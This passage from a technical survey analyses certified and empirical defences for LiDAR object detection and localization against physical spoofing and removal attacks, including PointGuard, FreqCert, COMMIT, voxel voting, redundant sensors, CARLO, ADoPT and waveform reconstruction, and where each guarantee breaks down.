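A point-count certificate covers one cloud at a time, but each simulated attack in *ATLAS* lasts 3.2 seconds, or 32 scans. The limit applies to each scan separately, so a certificate for 12 added points covers up to 12 in every scan, provided that it holds for all of them. It may not, because the most PointGuard can certify rises from 2 added points to 12 as a car approaches from 40 m to 20 m. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, this takes 1.2 seconds, and an attacker can strike at the beginning, when the limit is still 2.

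Tracking makes some gaps in the guarantee less serious. Driving software links detections from one scan to the next, so it can keep tracking a car that the detector misses. For example, if it keeps a missing car for five scans, one correct detection in every five is enough. It can also predict where the car should be and classify the points in that region even if the detector found nothing there, as long as enough of the car's points remain.

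Errors can build up over several scans while every label stays correct. If an attacker makes a car appear a further 20 cm nearer in each scan, at ten scans a second the car seems to approach 2 m/s faster than it does. Similarly, the moving wall in *D-SLAMSpoof* causes small mismatches between scans that add up to a large localization error.

Some detectors combine several scans into one cloud. With four scans, a car that returns 280 points per scan has 1,120 points, and PointGuard's ceiling rises from 12 added points to 49 (calculated). That is still about 12 points per scan if the attack affects all four equally, but an attack that affects only one scan can add all 49 points to it without exceeding the ceiling.

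The guarantee in *Synergistic Simplex* does cover the whole drive. Bansal and colleagues assume that the vehicle starts in a safe state and that the verified software can always choose an action that leads to another safe state, so the vehicle stays safe at every step. The guarantee does not hold while a removal laser hides a real obstacle from the verified software.

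## Guarantees that limit the attacker by something other than a number of points

A point count describes a physical attacker rather poorly, because the same roof object adds 36 points at 20 m and 140 at 10 m, and a laser aimed at one sensor can change five points or five thousand. More natural limits would be the size of the object, the angle the laser covers or the number of sensors it reaches. Published certificates limit how far points move, how far a car turns or shifts, and how much space the false points occupy.

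### How far the points move

FreqCert, the 2025 certificate by Zhou and colleagues, limits the total displacement, the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move. The method links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and splits the shape of this network into low and high frequencies. Points that respond most strongly to similar frequencies tend to go into the same group. The classifier labels each of 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, and a majority vote decides the final label. A small displacement should leave most points in the same groups.

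On ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per cloud, FreqCert certified some clouds up to a displacement of 0.12, while randomized smoothing certified none beyond 0.02. The proof assumes that each cloud fits inside a sphere of radius 1, so 0.12 corresponds to about 27 cm for a car 3.9 m long. One point could move 27 cm while the others stay fixed, or all 280 points of a car 20 m away could move 1.6 cm each (calculated).

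An injected point usually lands metres away from the one it replaces. Moving one point by 5 m exceeds the limit 18-fold, and a deleted point has no new position, so its shift cannot be measured. The reshaped traffic cone comes closest to this threat model because its surface moves only a little, but it would still exceed the limit if each of its 210 points moved 2 cm. The total L2 shift would be 29 cm, and the limit for an object that small is about 6 cm.

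Even these limits are probably too generous, because the proof has gaps. Its argument is that most points stay in their groups, but those points have still moved, and the proof does not rule out the classifier labelling a group of moved points differently. The formula for the certified displacement also multiplies by the square root of the number of frequencies, whereas the preceding step divides by it. With the 128 frequencies used, the result is 64 times too large. The corrected limit for the car would be about 4 mm, so the published 0.12 is best treated as unproved.

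### Turning or shifting a real car

*COMMIT*, by Huang and colleagues, lets the attacker vary only one quantity, either the angle by which the car ahead turns or its distance. The method divides the permitted range into steps of 0.1 degrees or 1 cm and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the input at each step. To cover the values between steps, it assumes that the input changes no more within a step than between the step's endpoints. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

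The tests covered four detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, with 62 scenarios for turning and 62 for shifting. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of scenarios in which the detector provably reports the car with confidence of at least 0.8. The second is the share in which its box provably overlaps the true one by at least 0.5.

| Detector | Input | Turned up to 10° | Turned up to 30° | 10 to 11 m ahead | 10 to 15 m ahead |
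|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 65% / 42% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 89% / 100% | 50% / 53% | 68% / 79% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

All four detectors scored 100% on both measures without an attack. FocalsConv is guaranteed to still detect a car that has been turned, but has no guarantee about where it places the box. CLOCs is the only detector with useful guarantees for both detection and box position across the full ranges.

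In *COMMIT*, the car really moves, so the detector should report its new position. A laser that makes a car appear 5 m nearer can produce a similar point cloud while the car stays where it is. A LiDAR detector that provably reports the new position of a shifted car would also report the false position, so this kind of guarantee gives no protection against a displacement attack.

The method's noise allows for some arbitrary changes, but only small ones. With the larger noise setting (a standard deviation of 0.5) and 1,000 samples, it cannot certify anything once a single point moves more than about 1.4 m (calculated, assuming coordinates in metres). The guarantee therefore does not cover most injected points, even when they replace real ones and the size of the cloud stays the same.

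### How much space the false points occupy

A placed object adds points that lie close together, so Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues, in *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, divide space into small cubes called voxels. Their method classifies the points in a few randomly chosen non-empty voxels, repeats this 10,000 times and takes a vote. An attacker who puts 500 points into one voxel affects only that voxel. The proof therefore limits the number of affected voxels, however many points they contain.

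Denipitiyage and colleagues added a ball of up to 500 points to ModelNet40 clouds with 1,024 points. With many points in the ball, their method labelled about 75% of the clouds correctly and PointGuard about 45%. With fewer than 75 points, the two methods did about equally well. These accuracies were measured against particular attacks, and the researchers give no certified accuracy.

LiDAR does not produce clusters that dense on a distant car. A ball of 10 cm radius at 20 m returns about 3 points to the KITTI sensor. Voxels could still help, because several neighbouring points count as one change.

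If voxels are 20 cm wide, the back of a car at 20 m fills about 72 of them, with about 4 points in each, so four voxels give the classifier the same 16 points per vote as PointGuard. The published theorem counts only voxels that already contain points, so for an object in empty space, one can instead apply Liu and colleagues' condition for added points to voxels. A perfect classifier could then tolerate 13 added voxels. The smaller version of the roof object touches between 12 and 20, depending on how it lies across the grid, so it can fall within or outside this limit. Its point count was three times PointGuard's limit.

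The result improves at close range, such as 10 m, where two voxels hold about 31 points. With two voxels per vote, the limit there rises to 29 added voxels, enough for the roof object in any position. Voxels would also help with occlusion. If a van hides half of the car's 72 voxels, four voxels per vote can certify the label when the winner's lead is above 94.3%. With 16 single points per vote, certifying the label after the same loss required about 2.7 million subsamples that all got the same label.

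All these limits are calculated, and nobody seems to have tested them on cars. Four small patches of a car are probably harder to recognise than 16 points spread across it. But counting voxels still seems the most promising of the published alternatives to counting points for placed objects and partial occlusion. It does little against laser attacks, because a false surface the size of a car changes every voxel, and high-frequency removal scatters points over many of them.

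### How wide an angle the laser covers

The widest laser attacks described earlier covered about 86 degrees. Suppose the software divides a scan into 36 sectors of 10 degrees, processes each separately and takes a majority vote. An attack 80 degrees wide covers 22% of the circle and touches eight or nine sectors. That leaves at least 27 untouched, which looks like a safe majority.

But a car seen from behind at 20 m is 5.2 degrees wide, so it lies in one or two sectors, and the attacker targets those. The intact sectors contain the same points whether or not the car is there, so no way of combining their votes can recover it, and a majority vote would report an empty road with high confidence.

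A sector vote could work for estimating the vehicle's own position, because buildings and trees in every direction help locate it. Suppose the software computes a separate position from each of eight 45-degree sectors and takes the median of each coordinate. An 80-degree attack touches at most three sectors, so the median lies within the range of the five intact estimates, whatever the attacker does to the other three. If those five are accurate to 0.29 m in each coordinate, the median is too.

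This guarantee requires enough landmarks in every sector, and the open areas where the localization attack by Nagata and colleagues works best often have too few. If a sector contains only a long, flat wall, LiDAR can measure the vehicle's distance from the wall but not its position along it. The electromagnetic attack by Jin and colleagues also violates the angular limit, because it affects almost every direction at once.

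### How many sensors the attacker reaches

A car with three LiDARs could run a separate detector on each and accept an object only if at least two detectors report it. If an attacker controls one sensor, a real car still gets two votes and a phantom gets only one. The number of points the attacker changes does not matter, so the guarantee covers both injection and removal. It rests on four premises:

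- The attacker reaches only one sensor.
- All three sensors have a view of the place in question.
- The detectors on the two intact sensors both give the right answer.
- The software compares the detectors' results and does not merge the point clouds first.

The third premise can exclude many cars from the guarantee. Since the attacker can choose which sensor to attack, the guarantee covers a car only if all three detectors find it without an attack. If each detector finds 90% of cars and their errors are independent, 73% of cars are found by all three. That share is higher if the detectors tend to miss the same cars.

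*Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) simulated vehicles with one, two and three 16-beam sensors and attacked only the central sensor, across 3,115 scenes. When a removal attack 40 degrees wide deleted about 3,100 points, its success rate against cars was about 65% lower with two sensors than with one, and 83% lower with three. The attack by Hau and colleagues, which moves points off an object, was 75% less successful with two sensors and 83% less successful with three when it could move up to 400 points.

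These are large improvements, but the driving software merged the point clouds before detecting objects, so the results do not test a two-of-three vote. Merging helps against removal, since the other sensors fill the gap, but it keeps all the injected points.

The study also shows where the premises can fail. With two sensors, deleting one sensor's points leaves roughly what the other sensor sees. The attack still hid some cars, so one intact sensor was not always enough to detect them. The single-sensor detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack, so the apparent improvements for pedestrians mean little.

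The assumption that the attacker reaches only one sensor is doubtful for the two-sensor layout, where the sensors were 7 cm apart. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* that an attacker's laser beam spreads over an area wider than a sensor. One beam could therefore hit both sensors, and high-frequency removal does not need to match the timing of either. Lee and colleagues placed the sensors 55 cm apart in the three-sensor layout, which makes the assumption more plausible, but they leave simultaneous attacks on several sensors to future work.

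This guarantee does not cover placed objects, because all three sensors measure the roof object correctly and three similar detectors are likely to make the same mistake. A van can also block three neighbouring sensors at once.

### Checking whether the points make physical sense

Several defences check for signs that a scan could not come from a real scene. CARLO, by Sun and colleagues, divides the box around each detected object into cells 25 cm wide and calculates the share that laser pulses passed through. Pulses pass through most of the box around a phantom made of 60 points, whereas a real car would block them from reaching most of that space.

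This free-space check takes about 100 milliseconds per car, too slow for a busy road. CARLO therefore starts with a faster test, which counts the points that lie behind the box as seen from the sensor, and runs the full check only on unclear cases. This reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds. CARLO caught about 95% of the phantoms, and at least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were fake. The few real vehicles it rejected were all at least 40 m away. An attack designed to evade CARLO by shrinking the detected box failed.

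The phantoms in these tests had at most 200 points and stood 5 to 8 m away. If a laser reproduces the complete surface of a car, as in the later work by Sato and colleagues, the false points replace the returns from behind the phantom. The box then appears to block the pulses as a real car would, so CARLO has no anomaly to detect.

In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) retested CARLO on nuScenes and got far worse results. It flagged 48% to 54% of attacked scans but also 47% to 48% of clean ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. The sparser 32-beam data probably contributed. Sun and colleagues also judged individual boxes, whereas Cho and colleagues judged whole scans. A check that wrongly rejects 3% of boxes raises a false alarm in 46% of scans with 20 boxes.

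*ADoPT* checks whether objects move consistently over time. It estimates how the points in the last ten scans were moving, predicts where they should be now, and looks for clusters in the new scan that match no predicted points. It detected 85.4% of sparse phantoms of up to 64 points and mistakenly flagged 9.3% of clean scans. For denser phantoms of up to 200 points, it detected 95% to 98% and mistakenly flagged 4.5% of clean scans. At ten scans a second, a 4.5% rate means a false alarm about every two seconds.

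The two results use different settings, and a defender does not know which kind of attack to expect. Cho and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings that did best in the same tests, so rates on new data may be lower. The more sensitive setting ignores clusters of fewer than nine points, so it would ignore the five-point attacks of Chen and colleagues. The check takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 m. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the accuracy. *ADoPT* was built for phantoms that appear in a single scan and does not address removal.

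### Repairing the point cloud

In 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues published a defence against objects placed around a car to hide it. It looks for a car-shaped cluster of points ahead that the detector has not reported. A neural network then estimates the surface of an ordinary vehicle inside the cluster. The defence removes points too far from this surface and passes the rest to the detector. The researchers report high detection rates and little delay, in simulation and on the road. An earlier method that searched for the harmful points needed several seconds per scan.

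This approach works well for roof objects and drones because it doesn't require information about their shape. It assumes that the hidden vehicle has an ordinary shape and that the objects do not overlap it. It cannot start if a laser has removed the whole cluster. It can also delete real obstacles, such as a board beside the car, so the vehicle using it should keep the original points for collision avoidance.

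For high-frequency removal, Yoshida and colleagues use the full waveform, which is the sensor's brief recording of how the strength of the incoming light changes over time in each direction. The sensor normally computes a point from the strongest peak and discards the recording. Even during an attack, the recording often still contains the weaker echo from the real object.

Modern sensors measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam covers the whole sensor, so all the receivers active at that moment record the same false pulses, while the real echoes differ with the distance of each surface. Subtracting what the recordings have in common left some false pulses and removed real echoes. PULSAR-Net instead uses a neural network to mark the false pulses. It was trained entirely on synthetic data, but on a production-ready sensor it recovered 92% of the vehicles hidden by the attack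 when the sensor was stationary and 73% while driving. The defence needs the full waveform, which most sensors do not output.

### From a measured rate to a proof

When the recovery rate is 92%, an attacker can look for cases in the other 8%, so a future attack may have less than a 92% chance of failing. A proof would have to rule those cases out, which requires explicit limits on the attacker.

CARLO's idea could support such a proof if one also limits the number of false points. Suppose the software rejects any car-sized box when at least half of the pulses aimed at it pass through. An attacker with 200 false points can block at most 200 of those pulses. The KITTI sensor aims at least 400 pulses at the back of a car up to about 16 m away, so the software would reject every phantom car within that distance. Against 4,200 false points, the guarantee would hold only up to 3.6 m. Both distances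 are calculated.

This guarantee would address phantoms directly, without needing a clean cloud or an original label. But it assumes that no real object partly hides the box and that every pulse passing through the box returns from something behind it, such as a road or a wall. Only about 105 pulses reach a pedestrian-sized box at 20 m, so 53 false points could be enough to pass the check. The rule would also reject a real car if too many pulses passed through its windows.

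Proofs for the other defences would need stronger assumptions. A proof for *ADoPT* would have to assume that the earlier scans are clean and that real objects never appear suddenly, although a pedestrian can step out from behind a van. A proof for the defence by Zhang, Liu and colleagues would need a complete list of possible vehicle shapes and a minimum gap between the vehicle and any placed object.

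A proof for waveform reconstruction would have to assume that all receivers active at the same moment record the same false pulses, and that no false pulse covers the real echo. It would also need a guarantee for the network that separates real echoes from false pulses. But the waveform can contain an echo that is missing from the point cloud, so reconstruction could recover a car even when the attack has removed all of its points.
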